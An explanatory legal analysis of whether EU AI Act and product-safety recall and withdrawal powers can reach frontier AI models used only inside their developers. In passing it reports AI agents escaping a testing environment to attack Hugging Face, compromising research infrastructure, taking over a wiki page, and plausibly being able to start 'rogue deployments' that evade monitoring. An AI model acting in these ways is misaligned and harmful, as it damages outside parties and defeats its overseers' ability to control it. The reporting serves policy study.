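# Legal powers over frontier AI models used only inside their developers

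## What is a model used only inside its developer, and why might a regulator want to stop one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build these models and sell access to many of them. The companies also use their newest models themselves, before selling access and sometimes without selling it at all, to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. Researchers call this internal deployment, or internal use. It creates a legal problem because most powers to withdraw a product (stop its further supply) or recall it (get it back from users) are designed for products the maker has already supplied to someone else. Lawyers also disagree on whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model that no outsider can use.

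### Where internal use begins and ends

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". An AI system is a model, meaning the trained network, joined to the tools, interfaces and permissions that let it do work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the system must already be operational, performing tasks and generating value for the company. This excludes systems still in development, which the company does not yet rely on.

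A model's training, testing and internal use can overlap, although in principle they happen in that order, before release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, according to which the company gave staff several snapshots of the model during late-stage training, and use of them widened over time. Testing also overlaps with use because companies learn what a system can do partly by letting their own employees work with it, a practice the industry calls dogfooding.

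Definitions also differ on whether anyone outside the developer may have access. Meta counts a model as internal only if access is limited to its own personnel, whereas another definition in Pistillo's survey admits a few invited outside experts. Pistillo stresses that the restriction may be temporary or last for the model's whole life.

### What developers use internal models for

Some uses are ordinary office work, for example in legal or personnel departments. Others affect people outside the company who never use the model. Kwon and Casper mention content moderation and the analysis of private user behaviour, and cite Elon Musk's statement that his company's Grok model would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day.

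Governments and researchers worry most about these models being used for AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. (Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the human staff's working time. A follow-up posted on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching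 them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company conceded that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). Ideas still come mostly from people. Pre-training researchers credited humans with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

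AI generated about 90 percent of Anthropic's code by early 2026, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Kwon and Casper cite. Better evidence comes from an outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses risks from AI, had access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Humans still direct the work. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

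### How the set-up differs from a released product

Kwon and Casper compare the two kinds of deployment feature by feature. In condensed form:

| | Released product | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage limits | Fewer; sometimes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request |
| Permissions | Limited, metered and logged access through fixed interfaces | Access to company code, training runs and other AI systems; some staff can rewrite the system's instructions |
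| Users | Anonymous customers | Employees and other AI systems |
| Change over time | Distinct versions, which customers need to stay stable | Continuous adjustment, without natural checkpoints |
| Visibility | User reports, outside research, press coverage | What the company chooses to disclose |

A company has reasons to apply looser safeguards to a model it uses only internally. It knows the users and controls the environment, and safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable. It also faces less commercial pressure to make a model safe when no customers use it.

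Stix and colleagues sort the permissions into reading, writing and executing. An agent may read the company's code and research, write the training code for its successor, and run that code on the company's computing clusters. In the worst case, it could alter its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or the mechanisms that oversee it. In April 2025 they called much of this speculative, because there was no public evidence of what internal systems were allowed to access. OpenAI's November figures now document part of it, since they concern agents with execute permission, which launch and monitor training runs.

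The evidence on safeguards is more mixed, and internal models with fewer safeguards can still have some. Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and METR published a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to defeat the controls) on that monitoring in March 2026. OpenAI widened its own monitoring over the summer. How safeguards on internal models compare with those on released models probably varies by company and from month to month, and outsiders have little means of finding out.

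### How long models stay inside

In the best-known case, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Other examples from Stix and colleagues are Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and opened to the public in early 2024, and TestGen-LLM, which Meta used only on the code of Instagram and Facebook.

For 2026 the clearest case is again Anthropic. METR's assessment drew on three unreleased models, whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The oldest had been complete for at least three months when METR published on 5 November, and it was still unreleased. Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher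 because it counted the unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Judging the company by its products alone would therefore have underestimated its pace.

Stix and colleagues expect developers to keep models internal for longer before release, because a model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers may earn the company more through internal use than through sales, and because rivals cannot learn from a model they cannot buy. Competition for customers still encourages earlier release. A long delay is not in itself a bad sign. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine because the company used the time for safety research. A law that forced early release or punished delay would do harm in such a case.

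### Why a regulator might step in

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to find and stop them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

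In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the attack as autonomous. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model", a finding that Andrš (2026) highlights in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. A model that no customer had ever bought therefore had the largest known part in an attack on another company. By 30 September, METR's president, Painter (2026), had testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the attack and patterns across the industry, as recorded in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*.

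The longer-term worry is that automated research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, in the extreme case without people. OpenAI wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to a full version of this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned the same weekend that a main method of supervision, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable. Stix and colleagues add a political danger, that a company whose internal systems improve very fast could gather power without outsiders noticing. There is no evidence yet that this is happening.

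The current risk may still be modest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders have limited means of checking such judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. In the spring exercise, each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR admitted to holding back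 some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend or did not need. Companies also do not disclose every incident. Kahn reports that a separate group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki page and that the company did not disclose it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must file trial protocols before testing starts.

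A serious argument against stopping internal use is that the same models do safety work. OpenAI says that an automated researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn finds this circular, because it treats more powerful AI as the solution to powerful AI. A narrower version of the argument is better. Between 20 July and 6 August 2026, most of the computing power that OpenAI gave to experiments with its Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures, and an order to stop every run would have stopped those tests.

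### The halts that developers chose

No regulator is known to have ordered any of the steps that followed the Hugging Face attack. In its September post OpenAI described three.

- On 20 July 2026, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service on which it ran training, then restored it with significant new restrictions.
- In the weeks that followed it paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release.
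- On 7 August, on preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattack, it required staff to run the model only in higher-security research environments.

The first two steps interrupted training. Only the restriction of 7 August was aimed at a particular model and the conditions for staff to run it, so it is the closest to what a regulator might order. In the following week the computing power allotted to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allotment to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. Astra-class work had therefore been only about a quarter of the total. The research moved to other models, and its overall volume hardly changed. An order that names one model would probably have the same result unless it also dealt with the computing power it frees.

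The company also decided when each halt began, what it covered and when it ended. Pachocki does not think this is enough. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants the companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) points to a related flaw in current practice, which assesses a single model when it is publicly released. METR considers periodic assessment of the whole company much more promising, and it is the only kind that would cover a model that is never released.

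### Three uses of one model

We can compare the laws by applying them to an invented company, a Californian developer with an office in Dublin. It has a new, unreleased frontier model that no customer can access in any form. The company uses the model in three ways.

- **Use A** is a coding assistant for all staff, in Dublin as well as in California.
- **Use B** is a group of agents that do AI research on servers in California, where they design and launch experiments towards the next model.
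- **Use C** is a test version under evaluation. Staff measure what it can do, and nobody relies on it for work.

Only A gives people in the European Union access to the model. B may involve no one in Ireland, but it is the use closest to the fears about self-improvement. C would not yet count as internal deployment under Kwon and Casper's condition, because the system is not operational. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a testing environment.

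## Why do withdrawal and recall powers depend on supply to others?

Withdrawal and recall come from product safety law, and EU legislators used the same terms in the AI Act. Under product safety law, a company's duties usually begin when it supplies a product to someone else, and the authorities' main remedies stop or reverse that supply. A model used only inside its developer may never trigger those duties.

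### How the EU controls an ordinary product

The manufacturer of an electric drill must assess the risks, meet the EU's safety requirements, complete the technical file and attach the CE mark, which declares that the drill complies. It must do all this before it places the drill on the market, meaning before it first supplies that drill in the EU. The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, the official commentary on EU product rules, last revised in 2022, treats placing on the market as the decisive moment because its date also determines which version of the rules the drill must satisfy.

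Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), national market surveillance authorities check the goods on sale. They can demand documents, inspect premises without notice, buy samples under a false identity and take them apart. If a drill endangers its users or breaks the rules, the authority tells the manufacturer to correct the fault within a set period. Except in urgent cases, it must first give the manufacturer at least ten working days to reply. If the manufacturer does nothing, the authority must get the drill off the market by prohibiting or restricting further supply, withdrawing the drills that are still with wholesalers and shops, or recalling those that customers already have.

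Under the Blue Guide, a drill that a manufacturer builds for its own workshop is not placed on the market. Supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the finished product. The transfer can be a sale, loan, hire, lease or gift, and the product need not physically change hands. The Guide also lists cases in which a product is not placed on the market, including products made for the manufacturer's own use, goods still in the manufacturer's stock, and pre-production units transferred for testing while manufacture is still under way.

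The invented Californian company's internal models resemble products covered by two of these exceptions. Its coding assistant and research agents (Uses A and B) are like products made for the manufacturer's own use, and the version under evaluation (Use C) is like a pre-production unit. Another difficulty is that a model its developer changes from week to week may have no clear date on which manufacture ends.

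The Guide also applies the concept of placing on the market to each unit separately, so selling one drill does not place the next one on the market, even if the two are identical. AI models are not made in individual units, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that releasing one model would not by itself place an unreleased successor on the market.

### Why the law starts at the market

EU institutions passed these rules to create a single market. In 1985 they adopted a new approach, in which legislation covers whole industrial sectors and sets only the essential requirements a product must meet to move freely between member states. A product that is never put on the market does not need to meet them. A 2008 reform shifted the emphasis from the first sale to the whole supply chain, so that authorities could trace a bad product back to its maker. Both changes concerned goods in circulation.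 Dangers to a manufacturer's own workers are mostly covered by other laws, such as those requiring employers to provide safe work equipment.

Legislators have nevertheless sometimes extended product law to own use. The Blue Guide gives as examples the directives on machinery, measuring instruments, equipment for explosive atmospheres and civil explosives. Legislators usually do this by adding a second trigger called putting into service, which is the first use of a product in the EU for its intended purpose. An employer who gives a machine to its staff puts it into service, even if the machine was never sold.

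Cooley's *The new blue* (2022), a law firm's commentary on the latest revision of the EU's Blue Guide, notes that one of the new examples treats a manufacturer as placing a product on the market when it supplies the product to its own employees. That appears to contradict the own-use exception, which the Guide kept. The Guide does not bind courts, but Cooley reports that authorities rely on it heavily, so a regulator who wanted to apply these powers to internal use would have at least one official example to cite.

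The 2019 regulation also lets an authority require a harsher corrective step than undoing a supply, "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". This remedy seems well suited to a dangerous internal system, but it applies only to products that already fall under EU product legislation, which for most products means those on the market. If the manufacturer refuses to act, the regulation directs the authority back to the usual measures of withdrawal, recall and limits on supply.

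### What the AI Act took over

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, shows how closely the drafters followed the older model.

| Term | Ordinary products (2019 regulation) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supply for distribution, consumption or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Almost the same, for an AI system or a general-purpose AI model |
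| Placing on the market | The first making available | The same, for a system or a model |
| Withdrawal | Preventing further supply of a product in the supply chain | The same, for a system only |
| Recall | Getting back a product from the end user | Getting back a system from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use |

The first two definitions cover both systems and models. The definitions of recall and withdrawal, in Article 3(16) and (17), cover only AI systems, and the Act has no separate definition of either for models. "Putting into service" also applies only to systems, including those a provider supplies "for own use in the Union". The Act therefore applies directly to a general-purpose model only if the model is placed on the market, and lawyers dispute whether internal use can ever count as that.

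### Article 93(1)(c), word by word

The European Commission's *Article 93*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists three kinds of measure the Commission can take against a general-purpose model. Under point (c), the Commission may request providers to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Points (a) and (b), which cover compliance and risk mitigation, do not use these market terms.

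Under Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the "provider" of a general-purpose model by developing it and placing it on the market. OpenAI is plainly the provider of the models it sells. It is much less clear that a company is the provider of a model it has kept to itself, even if it has released others.

The phrase "restrict the making available on the market" in Article 93 presupposes supply, or at least the prospect of it. The Commission could ask a provider to limit a released model to certain customers, or to remove it from sale in the EU for a time. It might also be able to ask a company to delay a planned release. That could matter a good deal in the week before a launch, but the company's staff and agents would go on using the model as before. The wording is also narrower than that of the European Commission's *Article 83*, which lets national authorities "restrict or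 prohibit" the supply of high-risk AI systems that lack the proper paperwork.

If "withdraw" has the same meaning for models as the Act gives it for systems, it applies only where there is a supply chain. A released model often has one, made up of cloud companies that resell access and software firms that build the model into their products, and the provider can tell them to stop. An internal model has no such intermediaries. The Act doesn't define "withdraw" for models, so a regulator could argue that it has its ordinary English meaning, which can include taking something out of use altogether. The word's settled meaning in EU product law weakens that argument, as does its position in Article 93, directly after a phrase about the market.

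A model can be recalled only from someone who has received it. If customers use a model over the internet, the provider can recall it by closing their access. If the public has downloaded the weights, recall may be impossible in practice. The provider of an internal model can switch it off at once, but there is nobody to recall it from.

The missing definitions matter because "the model" is the trained network, not the system that contains it. A request to disable one coding assistant would leave the developer free to put the same network into another tool.

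### Could recall mean switching off internal use?

The strongest argument for applying Article 93(1)(c) to an internal model rests on the Act's unusually wide definition of recall. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, defined recall only as the return of a system to its provider. The final text adds taking a system out of service and disabling its use, both of which a developer can do without outside customers.

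A recall also requires that the developer has made the system available to someone. Pistillo argues that a provider, or its staff, could qualify as a deployer, because the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, without restricting the kind of use. On that reading, the engineers in Dublin are deployers, and a recall would mean cutting off their access. The definition of recall also supports this argument, since it refers to a system "made available to deployers" and omits the words "on the market".

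Consistency is also an argument for applying recall to systems still in the provider's own hands. The Act expressly covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use. If such a system is high-risk and its paperwork stays defective, the national authority's remedies under Article 83 are limits on supply, withdrawal and recall. If recall could not reach the system, the authority would have no effective remedy. EU courts are reluctant to read a provision in a way that deprives it of effect.

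For high-risk systems this is persuasive. Three objections make it weaker for an internal frontier model.

1. An employee normally uses a system under the employer's authority, so the natural deployer is the company itself. The company would then have made the system available to itself. Article 3(11) lists supply "directly to the deployer" and supply "for own use" as alternatives, which suggests that the drafters did not regard own use as supply to a deployer.
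2. The argument from consistency does not carry over to models. It depends on the Act's coverage of own use, and the Act extends that coverage to systems alone. A regulator would first have to show that the model counts as placed on the market because the developer has built it into an internal system. Pistillo considers that the more persuasive route for models.
3. Even a successful argument would reach little beyond Use A. The research agents in Use B run in California, with no deployer in the EU, and in Use C nobody yet relies on the system for work.

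The first objection is much weaker if the Dublin office is a separate Irish company. Its Californian parent would then be giving another legal person the right to use the system, which is the kind of transfer the Blue Guide describes. The Commission's power to request a recall might therefore depend on how the group had organised its subsidiaries. This is an odd basis for a safety power, and a developer could remove it by ending the Irish company's access while continuing to run the model in California.

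The contrary reading is arguable for Use A, particularly where a subsidiary is involved, but weak for the other two uses. A regulator relying only on Article 93(1)(c) would probably lose the textual argument over research agents abroad.

### The same condition in other recall laws

Laws on other products also link these powers to supply. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a general law on consumer product safety, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)346*, defines recall as the return of a product that has already reached the consumer. Decades earlier, the US Congress had deliberately tied recalls to commerce in the two laws below, though neither would normally apply to a frontier model.

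Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission order a manufacturer to repair a hazardous product, replace it or refund the price. The power covers "a product distributed in commerce". Congress defined distribution to mean "to sell in commerce, to introduce or deliver for introduction into commerce", or to hold goods for sale after they have been introduced into commerce. A prototype heater that never leaves the laboratory does not meet this definition, however dangerous it is to the people working there.

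The federal vehicle safety statute works in much the same way. When the Department of Transportation decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it orders the manufacturer to notify "the owners, purchasers, and dealers" and to remedy the defect. This procedure is designed for vehicles that the manufacturer has already supplied to others.

Recent practice has stretched the assumption that a recall requires supply to others. Since 2024, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recalls for the driving software of cars it owns and operates, and fixed the fault by updating its fleet. A recall can therefore work when the manufacturer still owns the product. But Waymo's cars carry paying passengers on public roads, so they are clearly in commerce, and because the company filed the recalls itself, no court had to decide how far the power extends. Among internal AI systems, the nearest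 equivalent would be one that moderates a social network's posts, since it affects outsiders every day. Agents that only design experiments for their developer are much less similar.

### Laws that start from possession

Some laws regulate anyone who holds a dangerous thing from the day they acquire it, whether or not they supply it to others.

Nuclear material is the oldest example. Section 57 of the US Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone without a licence to "acquire, own, possess" special nuclear material, essentially plutonium and enriched uranium. Transfer is only one of several acts that require a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can attach conditions to the licence and revoke it, and after revocation it may "immediately retake possession" of the material. A company that enriched uranium solely for its own experiments would need a licence, just as one that sold it would.

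US law on dangerous pathogens is closer to the case of an internal model, because most holders are research laboratories. Under a 2002 law, the government keeps a list of "select agents" such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Laboratories must register their "possession, use, and transfer" of anything on the list. If the authorities suspend a registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions on what to do with them.

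The government has used this power against its own scientists. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted work on select agents at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, over failings that included the treatment of waste water. Some of the work resumed that November. The halt was very close in form to a restriction order on an internal model, because a public authority stopped an organisation that sold no product from using something dangerous on its own premises, then let it restart in stages.

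The pathogen rules depend on a published list. A laboratory knows whether it holds the anthrax bacterium, and an inspector can count the vials. Frontier models have no comparable natural category, so legislators would have to define the covered models by the computing power used in training, tested capabilities or some other measure, and developers change their models constantly. An inspector can also confirm that a laboratory has destroyed a culture more easily than that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

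With such a definition, however, the research agents in California would be the simplest of the three uses to cover. The developer would have to register or obtain a licence before running them, and nobody would need to find a customer, a supply chain or a deployer in Dublin.

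## Does internal use bring a model under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act covers AI systems more widely than it covers general-purpose AI models. Article 2(1)(a) applies to companies that place an AI system on the EU market or put one into service, wherever they are based. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. A company's own use of a system can count as putting it into service, so the drafters had some internal systems in mind, but they wrote no equivalent provision for models.

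This gap is serious for a frontier model because the duties that would matter most apply to the model, so a regulator would gain little by showing only that the Act covers a coding assistant built on it. Most of the Act's rules for AI systems concern a list of high-risk purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a coding assistant does not normally fall within it. By contrast, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations), a level that current frontier models almost certainly exceed.

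Commentators disagree about how far the Act covers internal use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes the narrow view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Pistillo thinks the Act probably covers most internal use but calls the question open. Andrš, writing in the online journal Lawfare in September 2026, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Kwon and Casper list the Act's unclear scope as one of the gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight. Christoph Winter, who edits a Cambridge commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the new law's most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

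### Four arguments for covering an internal system

Pistillo finds four possible arguments in Article 2(1). The simplest, which stretches the text least, is that the developer puts the system into service "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The intended purpose is whatever use the provider has in mind, so a system meant for the provider's own staff has one. Pistillo's example is a developer that opens an internal system to employees in its EU offices.

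The words "in the Union" limit the Act's reach over internal use, but Pistillo describes their meaning as unclear. They could refer to where staff use the system, where the servers run, or where the results have their effect. In Use A (the coding assistant for all staff), engineers in Dublin send requests and receive code there, while the network runs in California. The most natural reading is where staff use the system, because the phrase follows the word "use". If the location of the servers determined whether the Act applied, a developer could avoid it by choosing where to rent computers. In Use B (the research agents in California), the people, the servers and the immediate results may all be outside the EU.

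The second argument reads "placing on the market" broadly. The term requires supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Pistillo interprets that phrase using the Blue Guide, which equates commercial activity with a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation, where the phrase includes use in a trader's own business. On that reading, a developer places a system on the market when it gives the system to its staff for their work.

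This argument would achieve more than the others, since it covers models as well as systems and would remove the gap in Article 2(1)(a). Pistillo himself doubts it, because it departs from the natural meaning of the words and would leave "putting into service" with almost no separate function beyond uses outside business. He also notes that one definition refers to use "on the Union market" and the other to use "in the Union", which suggests that the drafters meant different things.

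The deforestation regulation is also a doubtful guide. Legislators had a reason to cover own use, because a company that burns imported timber in its own furnaces harms forests as much as one that resells it. They covered it in an express definition, but the AI Act, adopted a year later, contains no such definition.

Thirdly, Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union". Pistillo's argument that staff can be deployers is also relevant here, as is the objection that the natural deployer is their employer. But here the objection may widen the Act's coverage. If the company is the deployer and its Dublin office counts as a place of establishment, the provision, read literally, would also cover the research agents in California, because it doesn't expressly require the use itself to happen in the EU.

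A court would probably not find that an EU office is enough to bring a foreign company under Article 2(1)(b). The phrase "their place of establishment", in the singular, suggests the place where a company is based. The EU's data protection regulation does cover foreign companies through their EU offices, but only for data processing connected with the activities of the office. Even if a court accepted the argument, the effect would be limited, because most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems and Article 2(1)(b) does not mention models.

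The last argument relies on Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo describes a foreign developer whose internal system does AI research abroad and whose staff in the EU then use the results. This argument fits Use B better than the others do, but it is hard to limit. If code counts as output, then code that an internal agent wrote in California and the company later shipped in a European product is output used in the EU. Software companies all over the world would then fall under the Act.

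Recital 22, which explains the provision, is narrower. The drafters wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rules by sending work abroad, and they referred to output *intended* for use in the EU. A team in Dublin that regularly works from the agents' results might meet that description, but one employee there who happens to open a research summary probably would not.

### How a model can follow its system into the Act

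Under Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that come before the Act's articles, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo prefers this route for bringing models under the Act.

The argument is that a developer has to build a model into a system to get work from it, and that giving the system to staff in the EU puts it into service. Under the recital, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, even though no customer has seen it. Only internal models that nobody has yet built into a working system would fall outside the Act, and Pistillo expects these to be few. He speculates that legislators may have left "putting into service" out of the rule for models because they thought integration made it unnecessary. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of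 AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of his analysis, which listed this omission as a possible objection and rejected it for the same reason.

Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would apply to systems built on weaker models and miss those built on the most capable. This is partly overstated, because a system built on a general-purpose model is still a system and the own-use rule can cover it, as he acknowledges in a note. Regulators would still lose the additional duties that apply to the model. He also notes a possible reply, that the rules for general-purpose models were always meant to be lighter than those for systems.

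Recital 97 then makes an exception, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote but does not work into his argument. It exempts a provider from the duties for models only if the provider uses its own model purely for internal processes, those processes are "not essential for providing a product or a service" to outsiders, and the use does not affect people's rights. A model that only drafts the minutes of staff meetings would probably qualify.

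The recital's next sentence seems to deny frontier models the exception. Under it, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for harm. If "always" overrides the exception, the developer of a frontier model cannot avoid these obligations by showing that its internal use is inessential. In Use A, the model would come under the Act as soon as staff in Dublin began to use the assistant.

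A developer could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, and that under the same recital they begin when the provider places the model on the market. That is a good reason not to extend "always" to a model that nobody uses in the EU. The argument is weaker for a model that already counts as placed on the market, because the sentence containing "always" directly follows the exception and would add very little if it did not limit that exception.

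### Is a coding assistant "essential"?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out its interpretation of the Act. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission states that it will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, considers them a de facto standard for compliance.

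Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* sets out the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. Most involve an outside customer or user, who might download the model, reach it through a cloud service or use it in a chatbot. The last example is a model used for internal processes. The European Commission's page explaining the guidelines limits this example to processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or those affecting the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites the example in support of his wide reading of "placing on the market", but he quotes only the words "used for internal processes". Read with the Commission's condition, the example supports covering some internal use but not all of it.

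The Commission's explanation has no separate rule for models with systemic risk, so even a company with a frontier model would, if it followed the explanation, ask whether the process is essential. The recital, however, suggests that the answer may not matter for such a model.

Suppose the assistant in Use A writes 90% of the code in the company's products, roughly the share Anthropic's chief executive reported for his own company. The developer could argue that no single model is essential, because its engineers wrote code by hand a few years ago and could switch to another model right away. OpenAI's researchers switched models in August, when the company restricted work with Astra.

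However, the recital's test is whether the internal *processes* are essential, not whether the model is, and a software company cannot provide software without writing it. On this reading, it makes no difference that another model could do the same job. The grammar favours this reading, and so does the purpose of the rule, because any fault the assistant introduces into a product will reach customers, however easily the company could have used a different tool. But this reading makes the test hard to limit. A company also needs accounts and a payroll to stay in business, yet the drafters are unlikely to have meant to cover a model that checks expense claims. A regulator would need some further condition, perhaps that the process contribute directly to what customers receive.

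Research agents are a harder case. Those in Use B work on the next model, and the company could keep selling its current one for months without them. The Commission might reply that a frontier developer's business is releasing one model after another, which depends on research. But "providing a product" fits something customers can already buy better than something they may be able to buy next year. Some agents that the company counts as research would still meet the test, for example if they write the code that delivers the current model to customers.

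A process can also count because it affects people's rights. Moderating posts on a social network clearly does. Using a coding assistant to record and score individual engineers' work might too, since data protection law gives employees rights over information about them. This condition is less useful against the dangers that worry safety researchers, because those dangers are mostly potential. If only actual effects count, an agent that breaks into someone's account would bring its model under the Act by doing so, but the duty to prevent the break-in would apply only after it had happened.

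The Commission's wording also does not specify where an essential process has to take place. The words "in the Union" come after the reference to people's rights and may apply only to that. If so, a company that used a model solely in California to write software it sells in Europe might fall under the Act, even without an EU office. This is the widest claim the text would allow, and it would be a bold one because the company would not have let anyone in the EU use the model or any system containing it.

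### How far a recital can extend the law

No article of the Act repeats what Recital 97 provides about integrated models. To show that recitals matter, Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the Court of Justice held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule. The Court added in the same sentence that a recital cannot itself be such a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998) it held that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify a departure from an act's provisions. Later judgments also rule out using recitals to support a reading clearly contrary to an act's wording.

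Pistillo relies on this case law to argue that Recital 109 cannot widen the exemption for scientific research. A developer could use the same cases against Recital 97.

The answer then depends on whether Recital 97 explains "placing on the market" or adds something to it. The articles do not settle whether a company supplies a model when it builds the model into a system for its own staff, but the recital gives an answer, and Parliament and the Council adopted its text. The recital's exception for inessential internal processes makes sense only if the drafters believed that some internal processes were covered.

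The opposing argument is that the articles already deal with own use, because the drafters included it in the definition of "putting into service" but not in the definition of "placing on the market". The phrase "should be considered to be placed on the market" also reads like a legal fiction, which treats something as having happened when it has not. Legislators normally put such a fiction in an article rather than a recital.

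The Court would probably accept the recital for a system that staff in the EU use every day, because the word "supply" is open enough to allow it, but it could reasonably decide the other way. The case for applying the model rules to systems used entirely outside the EU is much weaker, because Article 2(1)(a) requires placement "in the Union" and a recital cannot remove that condition.

A request for information would be easier to defend in court than a fine, because EU courts require penalties to have a clear legal basis. A developer could plausibly argue that the articles contain no duty to evaluate a model it has not supplied to anyone, and that it could not fairly be fined for breaching a duty that appears only in a recital. If it received a request for information, it could still dispute whether it was a provider at all.

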